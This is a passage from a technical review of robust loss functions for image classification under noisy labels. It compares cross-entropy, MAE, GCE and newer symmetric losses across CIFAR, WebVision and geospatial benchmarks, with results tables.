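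The threshold τ is hard to choose because the right value changes during training. In *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) reset it at every step. They fit two bell curves to the cross-entropy losses and treat the one with the lower mean as the clean examples. They then estimate the ratio of the mislabelled examples' average clipped slope to that of the clean examples, and choose τ to keep this ratio just above 1. Early on, all the examples have similar slopes and need little clipping. As the model comes to fit the clean examples well, τ has to fall to keep the ratio down, so the loss should shift gradually from cross-entropy towards MAE. This avoids MAE's slow start, but it relies on the high-loss examples being the mislabelled ones.

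### Building symmetric losses

An older way to make any loss symmetric is to divide it by its total over all K labels. Normalised cross-entropy, the best-known example, underfits for the opposite reason to MAE. Ou and Zhang found that its weights start high but shrink too fast as the network learns. On clean CIFAR-100, it fitted 32% of the training images, MAE fitted 10%, and a combination of the two fitted 92%. *Active Negative Loss* replaces the MAE part of such combinations with a normalised loss on the classes other than the label. This loss puts more of its weight on clean examples the network has already fitted.

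In 2026, Lemire Paquin and colleagues subtracted instead of dividing. They proved that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label, and that the split is unique up to constants. The symmetric part is

L_sym(z, y) = L(z, y) − (1/K) Σ_k L(z, k)

This turns squared error into MAE, up to scale, and cross-entropy into the multi-class unhinged loss. They also proved that, apart from trivial variations, the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never rises as the labelled class's logit increases. If the losses for the K labels add up to a constant, each one equals that constant minus the sum of the others. The others are convex, so each loss is concave as well as convex, and therefore linear plus a constant.

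MAE resists noise by taking weight away from badly fitted examples, while the unhinged loss does so by keeping weight on well-fitted ones. Comparing them helps separate the absolute pull of a wrong label from its pull relative to the clean examples. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the unhinged loss did slightly better than MAE and far better than cross-entropy, which suggests that the relative pull is what matters. The comparison is imperfect because the unhinged loss has no lower limit, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues had to rescale the logits to a fixed length first. The loss weights examples equally only with respect to these rescaled logits.

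Their two new losses combine these strategies. SGCE is the symmetric part of GCE and moves from the unhinged loss to MAE as *q* rises. α-MAE mixes those two losses directly. If all the logits are equal at the start of training, its weight is 2(1 − 1/K) for any α, which removes the slow start while keeping the loss symmetric. On clean CIFAR-100, α-MAE reached 74% accuracy, compared with 17% for MAE.

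Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, start from a function *h* of a single probability and subtract a multiple, *a*, of its values for the other classes:

L = h(p_y) − a Σ_{k≠y} h(p_k)

The loss is symmetric when *a* is 1/(K−1), and it then equals Lemire Paquin and colleagues' formula multiplied by a constant. Smaller values of *a* can satisfy a looser condition, which Hu and Ma call asymmetry, under which the loss is lowest when the network is certain of the most likely label for an image, provided one label is more likely than any other.

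Whether a loss meets this condition depends on how much the slope of *h* varies. With *a* = 0 and symmetric noise, their theorem guarantees it for unambiguous images if the steepest slope is at most (1 − η)(K − 1)/η times the shallowest. For ten classes, this limit is 13.5 at 40% noise and 2.25 at 80%. The slope of cross-entropy, 1/p_y, has no upper limit, so it fails at any noise rate. Partly clipped cross-entropy has slopes between 1 and τ, so a τ of 10 passes at 40% noise but not at 80%. This makes Zhang and Sabuncu's point about 1/p_y more exact, because it shows that the factor can give extra weight to low-probability examples without spoiling the minimiser, as long as its upper limit is low enough for the noise rate.

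Hu and Ma add a second kind of loss that compares the labelled class with every other class, one at a time, using only the two classes' probabilities. They suspect that when a network memorises a wrong label, the probabilities of unrelated classes rise too, and this loss penalises that rise. On data with human labelling errors, the two kinds of loss together did better than either alone.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

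A cat labelled "dog" and a correctly labelled dog that looks like a cat can have the same p_y, and any loss that depends only on p_y then gives them the same weight. No choice of *q*, τ or *k* can reduce the weight of one without reducing the weight of the other. A loss that ignored all the worst-fitted images in ImageNet would also ignore many correct labels, since 42% of those images were correctly labelled in Guo's count.

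Staats and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of bounded losses, which can treat legitimate examples as outliers and leave no gradient to correct the error. The problem is most extreme at the start of training, when a correctly labelled image in a task with a hundred classes typically has a p_y well below 0.02.

Focal loss does the opposite, giving badly fitted examples a larger share of the weight. It was designed for object detection, where easy background regions vastly outnumber objects, and it multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ to stop the easy examples from swamping the rest. With the common choice γ = 2, an example with a p_y of 0.95 loses more than 99% of its weight. The network has most to learn from badly fitted examples if they are hard but correctly labelled, but if they are mislabelled, focal loss concentrates training on the errors. In the batch of ten, it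 gives the wrong label 99.7% of the weight.

In Hu and Ma's tests on CIFAR-10, focal loss and cross-entropy were within about a point of each other at every symmetric noise rate, although on the simplest version of the explanation focal loss should be much worse under label noise. A small γ would explain part of this, though even at γ = 0.5 the mislabelled example's share would be 87%. A more likely reason is that networks trained for long enough with cross-entropy already memorise most of the wrong labels, so focal loss can do little further harm.

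## Accuracy under symmetric noise

The most direct test of the weighting is to train the same network on the same wrong labels and change only the loss. Wang and colleagues did this in 2019 with ResNet-56 and the smaller ResNet-20. They gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, drawn evenly from the other nine classes. The table shows the best test accuracy during training, the accuracy at the end, and how many of the clean and wrong labels the final network fitted.

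| Network | Loss | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Clean labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | Cross-entropy | 81.6% | 63.3% | 96.2% | 75.0% |
| | MAE | 67.0% | 66.9% | 74.3% | 8.1% |
| | Improved MAE | 82.2% | 81.5% | 93.1% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 81.2% | 67.0% | 93.3% | 34.3% |
| | MAE | 76.2% | 75.9% | 84.6% | 6.8% |
| | Improved MAE | 84.3% | 84.0% | 94.0% | 5.5% |

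With correct labels, ResNet-56 finished at 92.2% under cross-entropy, so the wrong labels lowered its final accuracy by 29 points. The network lost about 18 of those points after its best epoch. Improved MAE prevented nearly all of this late decline, but its best accuracy was only 0.6 points above that of cross-entropy. Stopping the cross-entropy run at its best epoch would therefore have produced almost as good a network, though that epoch is harder to find without the clean test labels that Wang and colleagues used. Neither loss function recovered the other ten points or so, which may be partly because the network had 30,000 correct labels instead of 50,000.

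On ResNet-56, MAE's final accuracy was 3.6 points higher than cross-entropy's, but its best accuracy was nearly 15 points lower. The MAE network memorised few wrong labels, but it also failed to learn a quarter of the clean ones. This pattern was more extreme at 80% noise, where the network matched 9.6% of the wrong labels, about what random guessing would give, but its test accuracy never rose above 15.2%.

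In these two networks, the harm also wasn't proportional to the number of memorised labels. Under cross-entropy, ResNet-20 fitted fewer than half as many wrong labels as ResNet-56, yet its final accuracy was only about four percentage points higher. A smaller network may have to disturb more of its other predictions for each wrong label it fits.

### From 20% to 80% wrong labels

Hu and Ma (2026) report a broader set of results. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, with three runs per setting. The table gives test accuracy for cross-entropy, GCE and BQF, one of the two losses that combine Hu and Ma's two constructions.

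| Noise rate | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | GCE | BQF | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | GCE | BQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 89.3% | 91.6% | 71.4% | 64.6% | 71.5% |
| 20% | 74.8% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 57.0% | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 58.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% | 40.0% | 57.5% | 64.6% |
| 60% | 38.8% | 68.2% | 82.7% | 23.0% | 46.1% | 57.0% |
| 80% | 19.2% | 26.3% | 64.7% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

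The cross-entropy accuracies are so far below the best-epoch accuracies in other work that they almost certainly come from the end of training. On CIFAR-10 they stay close to the share of correct labels (80%, 60%, 40% and 20%), as in the tempered overfitting described by Mallinar and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 they fall below that share at high noise rates.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues got similar results for their own loss, α-MAE, in the same year. Flipping 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 88.2% with α-MAE and from 93.5% to 69.7% with cross-entropy.

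Most real datasets have far fewer wrong labels than this. Staats and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate by redrawing 10% of the labels from all classes, which makes 9% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong. This lowered the final accuracy of a ResNet-32 from 91.3% to 83.8% under cross-entropy, but only from 91.7% to 91.1% under GCE. On CIFAR-100, where the same procedure makes 9.9% of labels wrong, a ResNet-34 fell from 75.9% to 69.2% under cross-entropy and from 73.9% to 72.2% under GCE.

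Early stopping reduces the damage at these noise rates but doesn't remove it. Amid and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on noisy validation data, and corrupting 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels still lowered accuracy by four points with cross-entropy and by two with their bi-tempered loss.

### How much the gain depends on the set-up

Several groups have compared cross-entropy, MAE and GCE at a stated noise rate of 40%. In the experiments by Staats and colleagues, the actual rate was 36% on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on CIFAR-100. The "last" label for the two 2026 papers is inferred from their low cross-entropy figures.

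| Dataset | Source | Network | Epoch | Cross-entropy | MAE | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Zhang and Sabuncu | ResNet-34 | best | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% |
| | Zhang and Sabuncu | small CNN | last | 62.4% | 74.3% | 64.8% |
| | Staats and colleagues | ResNet-32 | last | 65.7% | 74.1% | 86.8% |
| | Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 8-layer CNN | last | 69.7% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| | Hu and Ma | 8-layer CNN | last | 58.1% | | 82.3% |
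| CIFAR-100 | Zhang and Sabuncu | ResNet-34 | best | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| | Staats and colleagues | ResNet-34 | last | 46.5% | 2.5% | 61.2% |
| | Lemire Paquin and colleagues | ResNet-34 | last | 47.8% | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| | Hu and Ma | ResNet-34 | last | 40.0% | | 57.5% |

GCE beat cross-entropy in every comparison. The lead was between 9 and 17 points on CIFAR-100, but ranged from 2 to 24 on CIFAR-10. The results of the two 2026 papers differ most, although both used an eight-layer network at the same noise rate. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight decay separately for each loss, using data with 80% noise. Their cross-entropy network did 12 points better than Hu and Ma's, and their GCE network did 8 points worse. Weight decay probably explains much of the difference, since it also limits memorisation and the best setting depends on the noise rate.

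Accuracy also depends on the learning-rate schedule. For the results in the table, Lemire Paquin and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually throughout training. When they instead kept it constant and divided it by ten for the last 5% of training, GCE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 56.4% to 64.1% at 40% noise, and from 21.5% to 38.5% at 80%. At 40% noise, cross-entropy gained only three points, and α-MAE's lead over GCE shrank from 9.5 points to 0.3. Perhaps this is because networks memorise most easily at a low learning rate, which the second schedule uses only briefly.

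A new loss can seem to help more than it does if it is compared with cross-entropy results from earlier papers. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise and got 42.1% accuracy with cross-entropy and 43.9% with improved MAE, a gain of 1.8 points. Two earlier papers had reported 25.4% and 30.1% for cross-entropy with the same kind of network, a difference that Wang and colleagues attributed to optimisation details. Compared with those results, improved MAE would have appeared to gain 18.5 or 13.8 points.

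The best-known result for the bi-tempered loss also needs careful interpretation. Amid and colleagues reported 62.55% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels corrupted, against 53.17% for cross-entropy. They tuned the learning rate for both losses, and also tried many pairs of temperatures for their own. Their loss led by 9.4 points at 40% noise, but by only 4.5 at 30% and 4.8 at 50%. The lead is large at 40% because cross-entropy's accuracy fell by ten points between 30% and 40% noise, then hardly at all between 40% and 50%. One poor cross-entropy run at 40% could have caused this, and a typical lead is probably nearer five points.

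On MNIST at 40% noise, the bi-tempered loss reached 98.56% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 97.64%. Easy images leave little room for improvement. On Fashion-MNIST, Zhang and Sabuncu also found that the best-epoch accuracies of GCE and cross-entropy differed by only half a percentage point at a stated noise rate of 40%.

Even the five-point difference may depend on choosing the right checkpoint. Staats and colleagues used published settings for the bi-tempered loss and measured accuracy at the end of training. On CIFAR-100 with a stated noise rate of 40%, the bi-tempered loss reached 46.2% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 46.5%.

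### Overfitting under robust losses

An experiment by Olmin and Lindsten suggests that symmetry is not what protects MAE from memorisation, because a network that had already memorised wrong labels did not recover when trained with MAE. They used MNIST with noise rates of 30% and 50%, and a network with one hidden layer. Under cross-entropy, the network fitted nearly every training label within 500 epochs and its test accuracy fell. Under MAE, starting from random parameters, test accuracy stayed high. When they started MAE training from the parameters that cross-entropy had reached after 500 epochs, the network stayed overfitted, and its MAE on the training labels was lower than that of the networks started from random parameters.

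So memorising the wrong labels lowers MAE as well, but the networks that started from random parameters had not reached that solution. Olmin and Lindsten conclude that they were stuck in local minima. The example weights suggest why. MAE's weight, 4p_y(1 − p_y), is close to zero both when p_y is near 0 and when it is near 1. A wrong label that starts with a low p_y therefore tends to keep it, and a memorised one tends to stay memorised. But the weight isn't exactly zero, so a network can still slowly memorise wrong labels, which would explain why Ou and Zhang saw MAE overfit from a random start. This experiment is therefore evidence for the weighting, and against the symmetry theorem, as an explanation of MAE's robustness.

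GCE overfits more easily. Zhang and Sabuncu saw no overfitting at *q* = 0.7 in their ResNet-34 at noise rates up to 50%. But a small convolutional network, trained with GCE for 100 epochs without data augmentation, finished at 64.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. They explain that it had been overfitting for a long time by then. Truncated GCE, which gives no weight to labels with a p_y below 0.5, finished at 79.1%.

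Hu and Ma found the same problem on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under GCE, and under a combination of normalised cross-entropy with another robust loss, rose quickly and then stalled or fell in several noise settings. Accuracy also fell under improved MAE at 80% noise, with Wang and colleagues' ResNet-20 dropping from a best of 52.0% to 41.0% on CIFAR-10. In Amid and colleagues' MNIST runs, both losses eventually overfitted, although the bi-tempered loss did so later and less severely.

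All of these losses are lowest when the network fits every label, so reducing the weight of wrong labels delays memorisation but doesn't remove the reason for it. The protection can also weaken once memorisation begins. Under GCE, a wrong label with a p_y of 0.02 has a weight of 0.13. If its p_y rises to 0.1, perhaps because the network is fitting similar images, its weight increases to 0.36. Under cross-entropy, the same change in p_y would lower the weight slightly, from 1.96 to 1.80.

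### A hundred random labels for each correct one

A result in Rolnick and colleagues' *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) seems to contradict all this. They kept every MNIST training image with its correct label and added up to 100 copies of it with random labels. Their network still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. About a tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so the noise rate with 100 copies is about 89%, just below the 90% at which labels from ten classes carry no information. Hu and Ma's cross-entropy network classified 19% of its test images correctly at a lower noise rate, though on harder images.

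The main difference is that Rolnick and colleagues' network couldn't memorise the wrong labels. It gave identical copies of an image the same probabilities, so it couldn't fit a "3" on one copy and a "7" on another. Its loss was lowest when those probabilities matched the proportions of the labels, as with the ten copies of the cat photograph, and the correct label was still the most common. Their dataset also grew as they added noise, so the number of correct labels never fell. In the usual experiment, 80% noise leaves only a fifth of the correct labels.

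Mislabelled examples must have had most of the total weight in these runs, because they outnumbered the correct ones by about eight to one. Rolnick and colleagues argued that the gradients from random labels mostly cancel within a batch, so noise acts like a smaller batch size. Their result fits the theory for unlimited data and shows that wrong labels can have a large total weight without doing harm. In the usual experiments, they do harm only if the network can fit each error separately.

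### Pretrained networks

The networks compared so far all started from random parameters. Pretraining doesn't prevent memorisation. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained pretrained networks further, the networks fitted almost all the wrong human labels. But Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on fixed features from a network that hadn't been trained on the noisy labels, and it lost hardly any accuracy under symmetric noise. The damage therefore seems to depend on whether further training changes the features.

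The evidence on whether a different loss helps comes from real label errors, not symmetric noise. Hu and Ma trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the shop photographs of Clothing1M. Cross-entropy reached 68.0% and the better of their two losses 70.0%, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR with similar noise rates. In 2019, Wang and colleagues found a 1.5-point gap between cross-entropy and improved MAE on the same dataset. Their network saw each image only two or three times, so it had little chance to memorise the errors. Short training may therefore explain the small gap as much as pretraining does.

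### Separating the weighting from learning speed

A new loss changes the average size of the gradient as well as each example's share of it. Smaller gradients act like a lower learning rate and make weight decay relatively stronger. A loss could therefore look robust only because the network learns slowly and the experiment ends before it has memorised much, as seems to have happened with MAE on ResNet-56.

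Slow learning can't explain Wang and colleagues' results for ResNet-20, however. With improved MAE, the network fitted slightly more of the clean labels than with cross-entropy (94.0% against 93.3%) and about a sixth as many of the wrong ones. If it had only learned more slowly, it should have fitted fewer of both. Wang and colleagues used a different setting of their loss for clean data, though, so they relied on knowing that the labels were noisy.

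Staats and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results allow a finer test, because they ran MAE with two sizes of the constant added to the labelled class's logit, 1.5 and 3. A larger constant shifts weight towards badly fitted examples. The table lists the accuracies beside the mislabelled example's share of the weight in the earlier batch of ten, where p_y before adding the constant is 0.95 for the clean examples and 0.02 for the mislabelled one.

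| Loss | Mislabelled example's share | No added noise | Stated 20% | Stated 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE | 13% | 73.9% | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| MAE, constant 1.5 | 43% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 55.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 69% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| MAE, constant 3 | 90% | 76.5% | 61.1% | 44.2% |

Losses that give more weight to badly fitted examples are more accurate with the original labels and less accurate with noisy ones. MAE with the larger constant is even less accurate than cross-entropy at both noise rates. Adding a constant breaks MAE's symmetry, but GCE isn't symmetric either, and it is the most accurate of the four at both noise rates. The first two losses swap places in this order by 0.2 points at a stated noise rate of 10%, and the last two swap by 1.8 points at 60%. Ordinary MAE doesn't fit the pattern, because it underfits with 100 classes.

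The unhinged loss, which weights all examples equally, also did well at 40% noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues found that it reached 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about two points above MAE. On CIFAR-100, with the late drop in learning rate, it reached 65.6%, slightly above GCE and 15 points above cross-entropy.

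## Accuracy under asymmetric and human label noise

Symmetric noise spreads a class's wrong labels evenly over all the other classes. Human annotators make more consistent errors, mistaking a truck for an automobile far more often than for a frog. If 40% of the trucks in a training set are labelled "automobile", these errors form a pattern that a network can learn in the same way as it learns the true classes.

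When asymmetric noise labels 40% of trucks as automobiles, the network starts learning this mislabelling at the first step. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so the average push on a logit, over all the trucks, is the share of trucks with that label minus 0.1. The push is 0.5 for the truck logit and 0.3 for the automobile logit, so both rise. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, each wrong class has only 4.4% of the labels, so its logit gets a push of about −0.06 and falls.

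The next table shows the trucks at a later point, when the network's probabilities match the share of trucks with each label. Cross-entropy training pushes the probabilities towards these shares before the network starts to memorise. In each pair of weights, the first is for the wrong label and the second is for the right label.

| | Symmetric, 40% | Asymmetric, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| p_y of a wrong label | 0.044 | 0.40 |
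| Loss of a wrong label | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| Loss of a right label | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy weights | 1.91, 0.80 | 1.20, 0.80 |
| GCE weights (q = 0.7) | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.63, 0.56 |
| MAE weights | 0.17, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.96 |

Wrong labels that agree with one another no longer look like outliers. Their loss is less than twice that of the right labels, compared with six times when the wrong labels don't agree, and the model gives them too high a probability for GCE and MAE to reduce their weight much.

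*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies Chatterjee's explanation of early learning to such errors. Here the gradients of the mislabelled images reinforce one another, as those of correctly labelled images do, so the network fits the mislabelled images quickly.

### The usual flips

The usual recipe for asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 makes a fifth of all labels wrong at a stated rate of 40%. It also makes the classes unequal because it flips truck, bird and deer labels in one direction only, leaving 7,000 automobile labels and 3,000 truck labels. For CIFAR-100, Ye and colleagues kept the circular flips within groups of five related classes, so the wrong class is usually similar to the right one.

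The table gives test accuracy. MAE's figures come from Ye and colleagues, and the rest come from Hu and Ma. Both groups used the same kinds of network, and their cross-entropy results agree to within one percentage point. The headings give stated noise rates, which can differ from the share of labels that are wrong. In CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric noise and 40% asymmetric noise produce the same number of wrong labels.

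| Loss | CIFAR-10: symmetric 20% | Asymmetric 20% | Asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100: symmetric 40% | Asymmetric 20% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.8% | 83.2% | 73.6% | 40.0% | 58.4% | 41.8% |
| MAE | 87.2% | 79.6% | 57.4% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GCE | 87.3% | 85.6% | 72.8% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 41.9% |
| BQF | 90.2% | 89.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 68.9% | 60.3% |

Whether the errors follow a pattern hardly affects cross-entropy. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, its accuracy is about one point lower under asymmetric than symmetric noise. GCE loses 14 points and MAE loses 30, so both end up below cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, GCE's 17-point lead over cross-entropy disappears. BQF also loses accuracy but stays well ahead, and Hu and Ma raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 84.2% by tuning it for asymmetric noise.

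Early stopping doesn't restore GCE's lead on CIFAR-10. At a stated noise rate of 40%, Zhang and Sabuncu's ResNet-34 reached a best-epoch accuracy of 80.1% with cross-entropy, 76.7% with GCE and 45.5% with MAE. They suggest that the network became confident in some of the wrong labels because the noise recipe swaps very similar classes. On CIFAR-100, GCE still led by ten points at 30% noise and by four or five at 40%.

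MAE's result is surprising because the symmetry theorem's conditions for asymmetric noise roughly hold here. Training must therefore have failed to reach the minimum. Before a network can tell trucks from automobiles, the two classes are effectively one group with 7,000 automobile labels and 3,000 truck labels. The network may become confident in "automobile" for the whole group, and MAE then gives the truck labels almost no weight. If the network misclassified every truck, bird and deer, MAE's accuracy would fall from 89% with clean labels to about 62%, which is not far from the observed 57%. This explanation is a conjecture, which MAE's accuracy on each class would confirm or refute.

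Ye and colleagues also blamed some of the damage on the unequal classes. They added a term that pushes the network's average prediction over a batch towards equal probability for every class. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the term raised accuracy with their own loss from 77.6% to 81.5%. On CIFAR-100, where circular flips leave the classes equal in size, the gain was only about one percentage point. The term suits CIFAR-10 because its true classes are equally common, which may not be a safe assumption for a real dataset.

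Knowing the noise pattern helps far more than changing the loss. Forward correction multiplies the network's probabilities by the transition matrix before computing cross-entropy, so the product can match the noisy labels while the network still predicts the true classes. When Zhang and Sabuncu supplied the true matrix, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at about 71% at every asymmetric noise rate from 10% to 40%. With a matrix estimated from the noisy data, accuracy fell to 34% at 40% noise, eight points below plain cross-entropy.

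### Easy and hard classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained an eight-layer network with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and tracked its accuracy on each class. At the end of training, accuracy was above 90% on frogs but only about 60% on cats. Accuracy on frogs and automobiles had fallen between epochs 50 and 100, a sign of overfitting. The network had not reached the overfitting stage on birds and cats, but its accuracy on them was up to 20 points lower than with clean labels.

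Wang and colleagues concluded that cross-entropy overfits the wrong labels in easy classes and underlearns the hard classes, and that underlearning does more harm. The network gave correctly labelled cats an average probability of only about 0.5 for "cat", which they took as a sign of insufficient learning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at this noise rate cross-entropy's target is only 0.6 even for an image that is certainly a cat.

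Their conclusion about the relative damage also depends on how much the network memorises. In Hu and Ma's experiments, an eight-layer network averaged 58% accuracy at the same noise rate, lower than the worst class here, so overfitting must have caused much more of the damage there.

Wang and colleagues proposed adding a multiple of MAE to cross-entropy, which narrowed the range of accuracy across classes to 75–95%. Hu and Ma later found that the combined loss beat cross-entropy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, but by less than half a point with 40% asymmetric noise. The asymmetric noise procedure relabels birds and cats, the two hard classes, but does not relabel frogs.

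### Human errors

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabelled by crowd workers. Hu and Ma trained on both, and on data with simulated instance-dependent label noise.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Cross-entropy | GCE | BQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9% | 85.1% | 87.3% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | about 18% | 78.8% | 85.5% | 88.9% |
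| CIFAR-10N, "worst" labels | 40% | 61.8% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated | 40% | 57.9% | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100, simulated | 40% | 41.9% | 58.0% | 64.1% |

Results with human label errors fall between those with symmetric and asymmetric noise, as the mixed pattern of human errors would suggest. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, GCE's lead over cross-entropy is 24 points under symmetric noise and 14 points with human errors. On CIFAR-100, the leads are 17 and 2 points. MAE also beats cross-entropy on the CIFAR-10N "worst" labels, by 11 points in Ye and colleagues' runs, but it reaches only 3% accuracy on CIFAR-100N.

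The simulated noise is a poor guide to human errors because it gives results much closer to those for symmetric noise. Other simulations behave differently. In one that Ye and colleagues based on the mistakes of a trained network, GCE's lead on CIFAR-10 was only 8 points at 40% noise.

The 9% row is probably the most relevant to ordinary datasets. Compared with the original labels, these errors lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for cross-entropy and 1.7 for BQF. Choosing a good checkpoint doesn't remove the damage. Pan and colleagues picked the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out training data, and cross-entropy's accuracy still fell from 94.5% with the original labels to 89.8% with the majority labels and 77.9% with the "worst" ones.

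### When training turns towards the wrong label

If a network learned human errors as quickly as the true classes, no method would have an early phase to exploit. Pan and colleagues tested whether this happens on the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels. For a sample of images, they computed the gradient that each possible label would produce, then took its dot product with the gradient of each mini-batch in an epoch. A larger product means the training steps do more to raise the network's probability for that label.

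Early in training, the product was largest for the true class on both clean and mislabelled images. Later, on the mislabelled images, the product for the given label overtook it. So even with patterned errors on 40% of the images, the network at first moves mostly towards the true classes, though the margin can be small. For cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose only slightly faster than that of "dog".

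Strictly, the product measures the change in log p for each class, which reflects proportional growth. A wrong label with a low probability can therefore have the larger product while gaining less probability than the true class. So the turn that Pan and colleagues measured comes somewhat before the wrong label starts to gain more probability than the true class.

### Trusting low-loss examples

Many methods assume that examples with a low loss have correct labels, and train only on those. DivideMix introduced a version that fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the images that probably belong to the curve with the lower mean. This should work better when the losses of clean and mislabelled images overlap less.

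Pan and colleagues compared it with plain cross-entropy after 30 epochs of ordinary training. The last column adds their own method, confidence tracking, which also keeps an image if the gap between its label's probability and each other class's probability tends to grow. All results are for CIFAR-100.

| Noise | Cross-entropy | Low-loss selection | With confidence tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 61.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
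| Symmetric, 50% | 46.8% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 45.7% | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| Human, 40% | 52.8% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

Low-loss selection still helps despite the overlap, and its largest gain, nearly 20 points, is under asymmetric noise. In the truck example, a right label has a loss of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.92, so the right label still has the lower loss, though the gap is small. A hard cut-off can use this order, but GCE's gradual reduction in weight can't. Truncated GCE's threshold of 0.5 falls between the two label probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6. In Zhang and Sabuncu's runs on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, truncated GCE reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for GCE.

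Low-loss selection uses a single cut-off for the whole dataset, which is a problem because a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual dog can easily have a loss above 0.92. On the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels, Pan and colleagues found many correctly labelled dogs with an average loss above 1.2 over the first 30 epochs, in the same range as mislabelled cats. Averaged over the four settings in the table, low-loss selection kept only 69% of the correctly labelled images, while confidence tracking kept 82%.

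Adding confidence tracking to two stronger selection methods made almost no difference under symmetric noise but helped under asymmetric and human noise. This fits the idea that patterned errors increase the overlap. Low-loss selection also improved accuracy least under human noise. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and on these a wrong label may have a lower loss than the right one.

A network trained to detect wrong labels under one kind of noise may not work under another. Pan and colleagues tested one trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. Its selections improved accuracy by about six points under the same noise and by nearly seven with the "worst" human labels. But with 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy was about a point lower than with plain cross-entropy.

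### Photographs from the web

WebVision consists of photographs that web searches returned for the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and about 20% of its labels are wrong. Most papers use only the first 50 classes. On these, Hu and Ma reached 65.5% accuracy with cross-entropy, 69.9% with GCE and 72.2% with BEF, the companion of BQF. Ye and colleagues trained the same kind of network but reached 61.2% with cross-entropy, 59.4% with GCE and 68.3% with their own loss. GCE's benefit on this dataset seems to depend on the training set-up.

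Results for 50 classes may not carry over to all 1,000. Staats and colleagues found that none of the losses that resisted noise on CIFAR-10 could learn the full dataset with their usual settings. With so many classes, GCE with q = 0.7 initially gives examples only about half a percent of the weight that cross-entropy gives them. GCE did learn the dataset once they adjusted it for the number of classes.

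Differences are smaller on other sets of web photographs. GCE led cross-entropy by about one point on Clothing1M and by 1.5 points on Animal-10N, a set of easily confused animals with about 8% of labels wrong. The Clothing1M result is hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues found errors in the test labels and classes that overlap, such as "sweater" and "knitwear". They decided not to use it as a benchmark.

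### Maps and satellite images

Mapmakers label every pixel of an image, and their errors have a spatial pattern. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, simulated four kinds of error: labels shifted sideways, labels drawn at too coarse a resolution, loose outlines and missing objects. They adjusted the severity of each kind so that all four left the labels equally close to the clean ones, as measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU). This is the area that both sets of labels assign to a class divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes. The main tests used labels with an mIoU of 0.70.

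Five pretrained networks were trained with both cross-entropy and GCE on two datasets and scored on clean labels. The figures are averages in mIoU points.

| Dataset | Loss | Clean training labels | Drop from label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars from wildfires | Cross-entropy | 83.5 | 15.7 |
| | GCE | 82.9 | 14.5 |
| Land cover in aerial photographs | Cross-entropy | 47.1 | 4.8 |
| | GCE | 44.2 | 4.9 |

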